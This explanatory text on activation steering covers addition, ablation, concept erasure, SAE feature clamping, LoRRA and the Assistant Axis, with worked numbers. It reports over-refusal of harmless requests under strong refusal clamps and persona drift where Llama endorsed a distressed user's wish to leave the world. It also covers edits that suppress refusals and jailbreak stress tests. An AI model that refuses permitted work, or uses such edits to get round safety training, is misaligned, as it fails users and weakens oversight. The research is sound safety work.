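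A projection of 0 isn't necessarily neutral. The average of x and y is (2, 3), which has a projection of 3.6. If that is typical of the layer, ablation makes both texts look unusually informal. One remedy is to add the average projection back, which gives (3.6, 1.8) and (0.4, 4.2). This sets the projection to a chosen value, so it is a form of clamping.

Addition and ablation also test different things about a direction. Zou and colleagues compared directions for how pleasant a situation is, including the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate". This difference predicted pleasantness well, and adding it changed the model's text as intended. But ablating it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, which suggests the model also represents pleasantness along other directions.

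### Three operators, and others that depend on the input

Zou and colleagues list three operations, which they call operators. Linear combination is addition or subtraction, and projection is ablation. The remaining one, the piecewise operation, adds the vector to activations that already point towards it and subtracts it from those that point away:

h ← h + sign(h · v)v

Both x and y have positive projections on d, so with v = 4d the piecewise operation treats them as addition does. A third activation, z = (1, −2), has a projection of −1. Addition raises this to 3, so an informal text now looks formal. The piecewise operation lowers it to −5, which greatly increases the contrast between z and the other two.

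Zou and colleagues used this piecewise operation to help Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, refuse harmful requests. Adding a "harmfulness" vector to every request might make harmless ones look harmful too. They tested 500 requests, half of them harmful. When the requests came with a hand-written phrase designed to get around the model's refusals, the unsteered model refused 65% of the harmful ones and followed 98% of the harmless ones. Those figures were 78% and 95% with addition, and 84% and 96% with the piecewise operation. The piecewise operation also did slightly better than addition against an optimized attack string, and it refused slightly fewer harmless requests when there was no attack.

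*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* multiplies selected entries of the activation instead of adding a constant, which also makes the change depend on the input. Increasing the second entry by half adds 0.5 to x and 2.5 to y. This is similar to amplification, but it scales individual entries rather than a direction that runs across all of them.

### Erasing a concept from a subspace

A single direction may not contain everything the model represents about a concept. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle, which takes up two dimensions. To ablate several directions, researchers first choose directions at right angles to each other that span the same space, and then remove the component along each:

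h ← h − (h · d₁)d₁ − (h · d₂)d₂ − …

The right angles matter because removing a direction that overlaps with d can bring some of d back. For example, removing d from x leaves (1.44, −1.08). If we then remove the overlapping direction (1, 0), we get (0, −1.08), whose projection on d is −0.86.

Research on concept erasure defines the goal more precisely, as making a set of activations linearly guarded against a concept. This means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations better than one that ignores them. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem that this is true exactly when the average activation is the same for texts with the concept and texts without it.

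This explains why ablating a probe's direction may not erase the concept. In our earlier example with noisy data, the difference in means was (2, 1) and an ideal probe had the direction (0.5, 1). If we ablate the probe's direction, the averages are still 1.34 apart, and a new probe trained on the edited activations would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 76% originally. One method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a new probe and removes its direction until new probes fail to detect the concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another, RLACE, which trains a classifier to recover the concept and an edit to prevent that recovery. Ablating the difference in means makes the averages equal in one step.

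Belrose and colleagues found a way to do this with the smallest possible change to the activations, in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the formula as

h ← h − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (h − μ)

μ is the average of the activations and Σ describes how they vary. From right to left, the formula measures how far the activation is from the average, rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction, uses P to pick out the part related to the concept, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result. For a concept that is either present or absent, P picks out at most one direction.

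In our example, with equally many texts of each kind, the formula simplifies to

h ← h − [w · (h − μ) / 2] × (2, 1), with w = (0.5, 1)

LEACE therefore uses both of our earlier directions. It measures along the probe's direction and subtracts along the difference in means. The average squared change is 3.75, compared with 4.65 if we use ordinary ablation on the difference in means and then restore the overall average. If we already know which texts have the concept, Belrose and colleagues' "oracle" version reduces the average squared change to 1.25. It amounts to moving each group's mean to the overall average, by subtracting (1, 0.5) from the positive activations and adding it to the negative ones. Subtracting a constant vector can thus erase a concept, but only if we use a different vector for each group.

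Singh and colleagues note that a non-linear classifier may still recover a linearly guarded concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even a linear score can rank texts correctly more often than chance. Suppose all the texts without the concept score 0, while three quarters of the texts with it score 1 and the rest score −3. Both averages are 0, yet a random text with the concept outscores one without it 75% of the time. Erasure can also remove something useful that overlaps with the concept. SPLINCE, a later variant of LEACE, therefore keeps the relationship between the activations and the labels for a task the user wants to preserve.

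### Affine steering

Erasing a concept doesn't necessarily make the model behave better. Singh and colleagues point out that a model whose activations no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text. Moving the toxic activations to where the harmless ones are is a better way to avoid toxicity.

They looked for the best way to do this among affine functions, which multiply an activation by a matrix W and add a constant vector b:

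h ← Wh + b

Except for restoring an activation's length, every operation so far that applies one fixed formula to all activations is affine, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a matrix W and adds a vector b. Adding a vector uses the identity matrix as W, so only b changes the activation, while ablation sets b to zero. Singh and colleagues considered affine functions that change only the unwanted class's activations and give them the same average as the wanted class's. They proved that the smallest such change is to add the difference between the two averages. This gives a theoretical reason to steer with the difference in means, but only when moving one class, not when adding the vector to every activation.

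Addition doesn't change the spread of the activations. Singh and colleagues' other method, MiMiC, also matches the variances and the correlations between entries. Suppose that, along one axis, informal activations have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while formal ones have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Addition would move an informal activation at 5 to 7. MiMiC would halve its distance from the average, from 4 to 2, and place it 2 above the formal average, at 5. If the two classes already have the same spread, as in our earlier example, MiMiC reduces to addition. Singh and colleagues report that both methods reduced bias in classifiers and toxicity in generated text.

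### Which layers and which tokens

Adding a vector at one layer can be enough, since the vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. After an ablation, a later layer can write the direction back. If we ablate d after layer 10 and layer 11 then adds (0.6, 0.8), the projection onto d is 1 again. Researchers who want to keep a direction out of the stream therefore usually ablate it at every layer. Repeated ablation doesn't require tuning the strength, whereas adding 4d at each of ten layers would add 40d in total.

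Vectors added at several layers can also interfere with each other. Zou and colleagues found this with their contrast vectors, which they compute separately for each input. A change at an early layer carries through to later ones and weakens the effect of vectors computed in advance. They therefore changed the earliest layer first, then computed the next layer's vector from the altered activations, and so on. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat, they did this at every third layer starting from layer 8, with a coefficient of 0.25.

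Methods also differ in which tokens they change. Activation addition changes only the first few positions of the prompt, while Inference-Time Intervention adds its vectors at every position. Other methods steer only at the last token of the prompt. Wehner and colleagues conclude that steering at every step of generation is more effective, because the effect of a single intervention fades as the text gets longer, but that it also does more harm to the quality of the output. Ablation has a further reason to cover every position, because if we remove d only at the last token, attention in a later layer can copy it back from earlier tokens.

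### Addition as a change of bias

A vector added at every position, for every prompt, is a constant like the biases that BitFit trains, so a researcher can store it in the model. If a component multiplies its input z by a matrix W and adds a bias b, then adding αd to the output gives

Wz + b + αd = Wz + (b + αd)

so changing the bias from b to b + αd has exactly the same effect. If b were (0.5, −0.2), the new bias for α = 4 would be (2.9, 3.0). Turner and colleagues call their steering vectors "virtual bias terms" for this reason, and Xu and colleagues treat activation steering as a special case of changing a model's parameters.

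Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, write instead that a constant addition can't be absorbed into the weights. The two statements are compatible. No change to the matrix W can add the same vector for every z, because W multiplies z and the result is always zero when z is zero. The vector has to go into a bias, and many current models, including the Llama family, have no biases in these places, so someone would have to add one to the architecture first. Activation addition in its original form has no equivalent bias, since it changes only some positions and a bias acts on all of them.

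### Ablation as an edit to the matrices

Ablation, by contrast, fits into the matrices. If a component writes Wz to the residual stream, ablating d from its output gives

Wz − d(d · Wz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

where ddᵀ is the matrix that turns any vector into its part along d. We can therefore replace W with W − ddᵀW once and never intervene again.

For example, take

| W | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
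| First output | 2 | 1 |
| Second output | 0 | 1 |

With z = (1, 1) the output is x = (3, 1), and with z = (−2, 5) it is y = (1, 5). The edited matrix is

| W − ddᵀW | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Second output | −0.96 | −0.12 |

and the same two inputs now give (1.44, −1.08) and (−1.76, 1.32), exactly as when we ablated d from the activations.

Editing one matrix stops only that matrix from writing along d. To keep d out of the residual stream altogether, a researcher has to edit everything that writes to the stream: the table of initial token vectors, the output matrices of every attention part and every MLP, and any biases. The stream is the sum of what these components write, so if each one's output has zero projection onto d, the sum does too.

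Subtracting only a fraction of ddᵀW from W partially removes the direction, and adding ddᵀW amplifies it. Glass and colleagues used amplification to make five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters answer more briefly. They computed the direction as the difference in mean activations between prompts that asked for brief answers and prompts that called for long ones. They chose a separate strength for each layer because full amplification in every layer had produced garbled text. On requests for a very brief summary, the average answer length fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7.

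They then trained the edited models further to see whether the change would last. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the average answer was still 59.4 tokens long. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning it was 68.6, but results varied by model. The three Llama models kept the full effect or became briefer, Qwen3 14B lost most of it, and SOLAR 10.7B lost all of it. An edit that suppressed refusals also lost much of its effect under supervised fine-tuning.

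Even where the behaviour came back, the edits stayed almost intact. Averaged over all the runs, further training reversed only 0.4% of the change the edits had made along the steering direction. The models had apparently learned to produce the old behaviour in another way. A direction that controls a behaviour in one version of a model may therefore not control it in the next, even if the weights along that direction are nearly the same.

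### How far the equivalence goes

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations by changing its weights, and steering can sometimes reproduce the effect by changing the activations directly. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out when it can in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. For small changes, altering the input to an MLP has nearly the same effect as altering the MLP's weights, except that it can't reproduce a change to the MLP's last matrix. Altering the activations after the MLP can reproduce that change. But in a Llama model they examined, the MLP accounted for only 40–70% of the size of a layer's output, so they recommend intervening after the whole layer, on the full residual stream.

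On average, their interventions there came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. The interventions were small trained functions of the activation, not constant vectors. A single steering vector would probably do much worse, since it is the same for every input.

Even flexible steering differs from fine-tuning. In a simplified layer, the output is h + F(h), where h is the input and F(h) is what the layer adds to it. Fine-tuning the layer's last matrix can change F(h) but not h, which passes straight through. Steering after the layer acts on the whole sum. Adila and colleagues show that training the steering and the weights together can produce changes that neither can produce alone, and in their experiments this raised accuracy by up to 3.8%.

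### LoRRA

A researcher can also train the weights to produce the activations that steering would have produced. Zou and colleagues do this with low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), which attaches low-rank adapters to some of the attention parts of a frozen model.

1. Take an instruction and a response from an ordinary dataset, and write three versions of the prompt: a neutral one, one that adds "Give a truthful answer", and one that adds "Give an untruthful answer".
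2. Run the original model on the truthful and untruthful versions, and subtract the activations at each target layer. The result is the contrast vector c.
3. Run the original model on the neutral version to get the activation r, and set the target to r + αc + βv, where v is an optional fixed reading vector.
4. Run the model with its adapters on the neutral version to get the activation r′.
5. Adjust the adapters to reduce the distance between r′ and the target.

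The loss is

L = the sum over the target layers of ‖m × (r′ − (r + αc + βv))‖

where m is 0 for the tokens before the response and 1 for those in it. The training therefore ignores how the model represents the prompt and changes only how it represents its answer. For honesty, Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0, so the fixed vector played no part.

Suppose the original activation at one token is x = (3, 1), the contrast vector equals d, and α is 4. The target is then (5.4, 4.2), the same point we reached by addition. The adapters have no effect at first, so r′ equals x and the loss is 4. If training moves r′ to (4.8, 3.4), the loss falls to 1. The loss also depends on the remainder. The activation (3.96, 5.28) has the same projection on d as the target, 6.6, but its loss is 1.8 because it has lost the remainder. LoRRA thus trains the model to become more formal while keeping the rest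 of the activation unchanged.

LoRRA's loss has no term for the words of the output, but training with it still raised the TruthfulQA accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat from 31.0% to 42.3%, between the scores for fixed reading vectors and contrast vectors. The order was the same for the 13-billion-parameter version, which scored 35.9% without steering, 42.4% with a reading vector, 47.5% with LoRRA and 54.0% with contrast vectors. Contrast vectors need extra runs of the model for every input, whereas LoRRA does these runs only during training, when the adapters learn to approximate the result.

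Zou and colleagues also trained adapters to reduce power-seeking and immorality and tested them in text-based games. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the power score fell from 105.4 to 99.9 and the immorality score from 96.6 to 92.4, with no loss of reward in the games. Adapters trained to increase both traits barely changed that model's scores.

### Representation tuning

Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, trained an honesty direction into LLaMA-2-Chat 13B with a different loss. It has two parts. One is the usual loss on the output tokens, with a low weight. The other is proportional to

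1 − cosine(h, d)

which is smallest when the activation points exactly along the direction. For our x the cosine is 0.82, and for x + 4d it is 0.96.

The cosine ignores length, so training can raise it either by adding more of d or by shrinking the activation's other components. An activation with a cosine of 1 would contain only formality. This probably explains why Ackerman needed the token loss to keep the output from degenerating. LoRRA guards against the problem directly because its target includes the original activation.

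Ackerman compared the tuned model with ordinary steering and with a model trained only on the output tokens. On 20 morally awkward questions, GPT-4 judged the tuned model's answer more honest than the original model's 60% of the time and less honest 15% of the time. The figures were 50% and 20% for steering, and 30% and 35% for training on tokens alone. Ackerman concludes that tuning had a stronger effect than steering, but the difference was not statistically significant in a direct comparison over 41 prompts. The advantage over training on tokens alone is better supported, and it suggests that training a model to produce target activations can teach it something more general than training it to answer factual questions correctly.

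### The boundary between the two terms

LoRRA and representation tuning show most clearly how representation engineering differs from activation engineering as Turner and colleagues first defined it. In their table of steering methods, Turner and colleagues wrote "N/A" for using differences between pairs of prompts to change the weights. LoRRA does this, starting from the same kind of difference as activation addition. Zou and colleagues count LoRRA as representation engineering, but it can't be activation engineering if that requires a frozen model.

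The other differences between the terms depend on a researcher's aims, such as understanding the model or controlling it, but anyone with both versions of a model can check whether the weights have changed. We still can't predict a model's behavior from that difference, because ablating d from the activations at every step produces the same text as removing d from the matrices, although only the first method leaves the weights unchanged.

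Steering at run time and changing the weights differ in who can undo the change and when. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, consider steering a form of model adaptation, alongside fine-tuning and prompting, and name reversibility as one of its main advantages. An operator can switch steering off or use a different strength for each request. A change in the weights applies to every request and is copied along with the model. Anyone who knows the vector added to a bias can reverse that change by subtracting it. But a full ablation destroys the part of each matrix that wrote along d, and restoring it requires a copy of the original weights.

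## Clamping a feature and capping a projection

Ablation sets an activation's projection on a direction to zero, whereas a clamp can use any number. Researchers can clamp either the value of a feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or the projection itself, with different results.

### Clamping a feature

Suppose researchers want to set a feature to the value c (a single number, not the constant vector in the decoder). They run the model up to the SAE's layer, take the activation a, and do the following.

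1. Encode a, which gives the value of every feature, including f(a) for the feature they want to change.
2. Decode those values to get the copy â, and subtract it from a. The difference, a − â, is the reconstruction error.
3. Replace f(a) with c and leave the other values as they are.
4. Decode again to get an edited copy.
5. Add the reconstruction error to the edited copy, and let the later layers continue from the sum.

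Because the decoded copy is a weighted sum of directions, changing one value from f(a) to c changes it by (c − f(a))d, where d is the feature's decoder direction. With the error added back, the new activation is

a′ = â + (c − f(a))d + (a − â) = a + (c − f(a))d

The copy cancels out, so a clamp is an addition whose size depends on the input. In the worked example, the formality feature has a value of 1 on x and 4 on y. Clamping it at 5 adds 4d to x and 1d to y:

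x′ = (3, 1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.4, 4.2)

y′ = (1, 5) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 5.8)

The five steps give the same answer for x. The other active feature in x has direction (1, 0) and value 2.4, so the edited copy is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2.4 × (1, 0) = (5.4, 4.0). The original copy was (3.0, 0.8), which left an error of (0, 0.2). Adding that error to the edited copy gives (5.4, 4.2).

After clamping, the projections on d are 6.6 for x and 5.6 for y. They differ because the clamp fixes only the feature's own contribution, at 5, and leaves everything else that lies along d. The rest is 1.6 for x, mostly from the second feature, and 0.6 for y. As a result, x started with the lower projection but now has the higher one. Running the encoder again on x′ gives a feature value of 5.4 rather than 5, because the encoder's weights differ from the decoder direction.

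Clamping a feature to zero ablates it by subtracting f(a)d. This changes x to (2.4, 0.2) and y to (−1.4, 1.8), whose projections onto d are 1.6 and 0.6. Ablating the direction d would reduce both projections to 0. The two operations differ most when the feature is inactive. Clamping it to zero then changes nothing, but ablating the direction still removes any projection that other features produced.

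When a feature is inactive, clamping it to a nonzero value c adds exactly cd, the same as ordinary addition. This is the usual case, since most features are at zero on any given token. Even when the feature is active, the amount a strong clamp adds hardly depends on the input. For example, clamping a feature to ten times its highest observed value always adds between nine and ten times that value. The input matters much more for weak clamps and for clamping to zero.

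This may explain a result in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods. *AxBench* includes minimum clamping, which raises features below the target value to that value and leaves higher ones unchanged. It performed about as well as ordinary clamping, as we would expect if the features were nearly always below the target.

### Clamping the projection

Clamping doesn't require an SAE. To set the projection on a direction to a number k, researchers can use

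h ← h + (k − h · d)d

With k = 5, this adds 2.4d to x and 0.4d to y, so both projections become 5. Unlike a feature clamp, this removes every difference between the two texts along d. Ablation is the same formula with k = 0.

A floor is a clamp that acts only on projections below a threshold τ:

h ← h + max(0, τ − h · d)d

With a floor of 4, x moves up by 1.4d and y stays where it is, because its projection is already 4.6.

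| Operation | x becomes | y becomes | Projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 5) | 2.6 and 4.6 |
| Add 5d | (6, 5) | (4, 9) | 7.6 and 9.6 |
| Clamp the feature at 5 | (5.4, 4.2) | (1.6, 5.8) | 6.6 and 5.6 |
| Clamp the feature at 0 | (2.4, 0.2) | (−1.4, 1.8) | 1.6 and 0.6 |
| Clamp the projection at 5 | (4.44, 2.92) | (1.24, 5.32) | 5 and 5 |
| Floor of 4 on the projection | (3.84, 2.12) | (1, 5) | 4 and 4.6 |

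Clamping the projection is affine, so a developer could build it into the weights by ablating d from everything that writes to the residual stream and then adding kd through a single bias. The floor and the feature clamp are not affine, because both contain a maximum that affects some activations differently from others, so a matrix and a bias can't reproduce them.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

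Templeton and colleagues describe their clamping procedure in an appendix. They split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, change one feature in the reconstruction, and leave the error unchanged. They do this at every token position in every input. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) follow the same procedure in *Steering LLMs?* and specify that these positions include the special token at the beginning of the text.

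If researchers dropped the error, the later layers would receive only the SAE's copy of the activations. With the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, up to 35% of the variance in the activations could disappear, even if the clamp changed nothing. For example, setting the formality of x to 1, the value it already has, would return (3.0, 0.8) instead of (3, 1). A comparison with the original model would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of the SAE's poor copy.

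The missing part has structure and affects the model's predictions. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) cites an experiment by Wes Gurnee, who found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions affected a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. They also found that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones, so using a larger SAE probably can't fully substitute for keeping the error.

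However, the damage depends on the SAE. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced activations in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini with SAE reconstructions and found that its benchmark scores barely changed. Their formula makes the error term optional, but they kept it in their main experiments.

If the error is kept, clamping a feature to zero may not remove the whole concept, because the error can contain part of the concept that the SAE did not capture. In our example, the error contributes 0.16 to the projection of x on d.

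### The Golden Gate Bridge and errors in code

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its observed maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When they clamped a transport infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge in an answer that otherwise wouldn't have included one.

Their experiments with the code error feature are more informative, because it is clearer what the model should have written. They gave the model a short, correct Python session that defined a function for adding two numbers and called it with 1 and 2. With the feature clamped at 3 times its maximum, the model produced an error message saying that Python couldn't add two integers.

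They then tried a version of the code with a variable misspelled as "rihgt", for which the model normally predicts an error message. With the feature clamped to −5 times its maximum, the model predicted 3, the result of the correctly spelled code. When they also added the symbol that marks a new line of input, the model rewrote the function with the correct spelling. They caution that this last result was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

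Another feature was active on functions that add numbers. Templeton and colleagues clamped it at 5 times its maximum while asking about a function that multiplied 1 by 2. The model replied that the function returned the sum of its arguments and that the output was 3.

Such results are good evidence for the labels, especially as the features were mostly inactive in these texts until the researchers clamped them.

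### What values outside the natural range can show

Nearly all of these settings are values the features never reached on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results typically required such values. They suspect this is because they changed only one feature at a time, whereas several related features are often active together in ordinary text. They usually tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum. At around ±100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

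An extreme clamp can show that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the feature has this effect at its usual values, or that the model depends on the feature to produce the behaviour without steering. Clamping an active feature to zero is a better test of dependence, because the feature is often zero anyway. Templeton and colleagues ablated features this way on two prompts, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active a feature was and how much removing it changed the output. Many strongly active features therefore had little influence on the model's output.

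Negative values are even harder to interpret. The encoder never produces them, so no text could give the code error feature a value of −5. A negative clamp adds a negative multiple of the feature's direction. In the experiment with the misspelled variable, this made the model ignore the mistake, but the model might still have noticed it if the feature had been set to zero instead.

Clamping a feature to a larger value also causes larger shifts in features whose directions overlap with its own. If a feature is clamped to ten times its natural maximum, another feature with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to it shifts by about that maximum. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features with many close neighbours triggered refusals at much lower strengths than isolated features did.

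Some of the change may come from the size of the push rather than its direction. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes experiments with strengths of up to 2,000 on a Qwen model whose activations had an average length of 1,577 on the prompts. As controls, the experiments also apply pushes of matching strength along random directions and along an unrelated feature.

### The cost of amplifying a refusal feature

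O'Brien and colleagues measured what a strong clamp does to the rest of a model's behaviour. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini. To find features for refusal, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each of these features at 12 on 250 requests and chose the one that most increased refusals of harmful requests. The clamp settings in this study, such as 10 and 12, are feature values, not multiples of a maximum.

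The table shows the effects on WildGuard (a set of harmful and harmless requests), on attacks that build up over several turns of conversation, and on two tests unrelated to refusal, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
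| Successful multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The clamp made the model much safer, but at a clamp value of 12 its MMLU score was not far above the 25% that random guessing would give. The steered model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Refusals don't explain the drop, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the model refused a benchmark question.

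Accuracy sometimes fell even further when the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy, so the problem isn't specific to refusal. In one answer, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The researchers found a similar trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, where a clamp at 2.5 raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%.

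Weaker clamps reduce benchmark accuracy much less. When the researchers clamped two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini at 4, the success rate of attacks that add an optimized string to a harmful request fell from 53.8% to 13.0%. MMLU accuracy fell by only 3 points, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. A system prompt about safety also had little effect on MMLU accuracy, which was 68.0%, and it reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks to 29.4%. With that prompt, however, the model refused only 69.5% of WildGuard's harmful requests.

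The damage may occur partly because a refusal feature is normally inactive on a mathematics problem, so by the formula, clamping it at 12 adds 12d to the activation at every token. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier classifies a prompt as unsafe. A floor on the projection also limits the intervention, without needing a separate classifier.

### The Assistant Axis

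In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) set a minimum for the projection of a chat model's activations on one direction. This projection measures how closely the model is keeping to its usual character, the helpful assistant. They call the method activation capping. It doesn't use an SAE, because the direction is a difference in means.

The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help write a list of 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and five system prompts for each. Each model then answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per character. A language model judged whether each response played the part, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. For each remaining character, they averaged the residual stream over all the response tokens to get a role vector.

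They calculated a default Assistant vector in the same way, using the same questions with neutral system prompts or none. The Assistant Axis at each layer is

v = default Assistant vector − average of the role vectors

using only the role vectors from responses that fully played the part. Lu and colleagues also ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the role vectors. The first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis at the middle layer of all three models, so the difference between the Assistant and other characters seems to be the main way in which the characters vary. They recommend the difference in means for other models, however, because the first component may not always have this meaning.

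Adding a vector along the axis changed the models' behaviour as expected. Models pushed away from the Assistant took on other identities more readily, and Qwen often invented a human past with a birthplace and years of work experience. Models pushed towards it gave fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These ones told the model to play a character who would comply.

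The researchers also used the axis to follow conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding, but drifted away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Drift did not always lead to harmful behaviour, and the role of an angel was about as far from the Assistant as the role of a demon. In a separate test, the correlation between the projection after one turn and the rate of harmful responses in the next was between 0.39 and 0.52.

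### Setting the cap

Lu and colleagues cap an activation with

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v has length 1. This is the floor from our example in a different form. With v = d and τ = 4, the minimum is −1.4 for x and 0 for y, so x gains 1.4d and y doesn't change. The word "capping" suggests an upper limit, but here the limit is a lower one. Replacing the minimum in the formula with a maximum would turn it into a ceiling.

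To choose τ, they collected the projections of 912,000 responses from the earlier experiment, in which the models had played characters or answered as themselves. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped several neighbouring layers at once. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

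Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked, describes capping as a light-touch method that intervenes only when activations leave their normal range. Capping acts slightly more often than this suggests. Lu and colleagues note that the 25th percentile was close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant responses. Some ordinary responses fall below that average, so the cap changes them too, though usually by less than it changes a response that has drifted far.

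### What capping achieved

On 1,100 jailbreak prompts, capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary of the paper gives roughly 50%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few settings improved some of them slightly. This is a much better trade-off than O'Brien and colleagues found for the refusal feature, but the models, attacks and benchmarks were different, so we can't attribute the whole difference to capping.

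Even with a 60% reduction, about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks would still succeed, since without steering they worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same kinds of test that they report, so the results may look a little better than they would on new prompts.

The researchers then replayed several long conversations with the cap, keeping the user's messages the same. In one, the user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The original model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality", whereas the capped model hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the cap it recognized signs of serious distress. These are individual examples with simulated users, but they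 suggest that the cap also works when no one is trying to attack the model.

When Lu and colleagues capped the first principal component instead of the Assistant Axis, harmful responses fell less in both models, even though the two directions were similar. They acknowledge that a single direction probably doesn't capture everything about the Assistant, and that they didn't test frontier models or models that use step-by-step reasoning. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the same kind of character change with SAE features, uses a similar axis only for measurement and doesn't treat it as the single correct Assistant direction.

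Lu and colleagues capped the projection on every token, including the user's. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a small experiment that capped it only on the tokens Qwen 3 32B generated, in a conversation that normally led the model to adopt another persona. This was enough to keep its responses near the Assistant end of the axis. The projections on the user's tokens were largely the same with and without the cap, which suggests that the model uses the axis differently when it reads a user's message. Capping those tokens may therefore be unnecessary, although one conversation is little evidence.

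### Steering a feature without clamping it

The Assistant Axis work clamps without an SAE. Many other researchers use an SAE but, instead of clamping, add a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activation. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) added the directions of features that make language models repeat themselves. They call this "steering with SAE" and include "feature steering" among the steps of their method. *Look Before You Steer* also steers SAE features by addition, as do the main SAE experiments in *AxBench*, which treats clamping as an alternative formulation.

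Templeton and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen, use "feature steering" to mean clamping, so a reader can't tell from the term alone which operation a paper used. If someone steers our formality feature with a strength of 5, the projections of x and y become 7.6 and 9.6 with addition, but 6.6 and 5.6 with clamping. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* calls addition "decoder-direction steering", which is a clearer name.

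## Reading a concept and controlling behaviour

Adding, ablating and clamping all change a model's activations, but a direction can also be used to read them without changing them. With the formality direction d, a researcher can compute an activation's projection onto d to read how formal the text is, or add a multiple of d to control how formally the model writes. Reading succeeds if the projection is higher for formal texts than for informal ones, and control succeeds if adding d makes the model write more formally. A direction can work well for one of these tasks and badly for the other.

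### Why a direction can do one and not the other

A concept can be read along d if activations vary along d when the concept varies, whether or not the later layers use that variation. Changing activations along d controls behaviour only if the later layers respond to the change, which they may do even if ordinary texts never produce it.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call a direction "disconnected" if it distinguishes two prompts but does not affect the output, and "dormant" if it can affect the output but both prompts have the same projection onto it.

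A direction that combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one can look like the direction the model uses. Suppose a formal text has the activation (5, 1), an informal one has (1, 1), and the later layers use only the second entry. The first axis is then disconnected and the second is dormant. Projecting onto the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71) correctly distinguishes the texts, giving 4.24 for the formal one and 1.41 for the informal one. Activation patching along v gives the informal text the formal text's projection. This adds 2.83v = (2, 2) to the informal text's activation, which becomes (3, 3). The output changes because the second entry has risen from 1 to 3, even though it was 1 in both texts.

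Copying the whole activation would reveal the problem. The informal text's activation would become (5, 1), and the output would stay the same.

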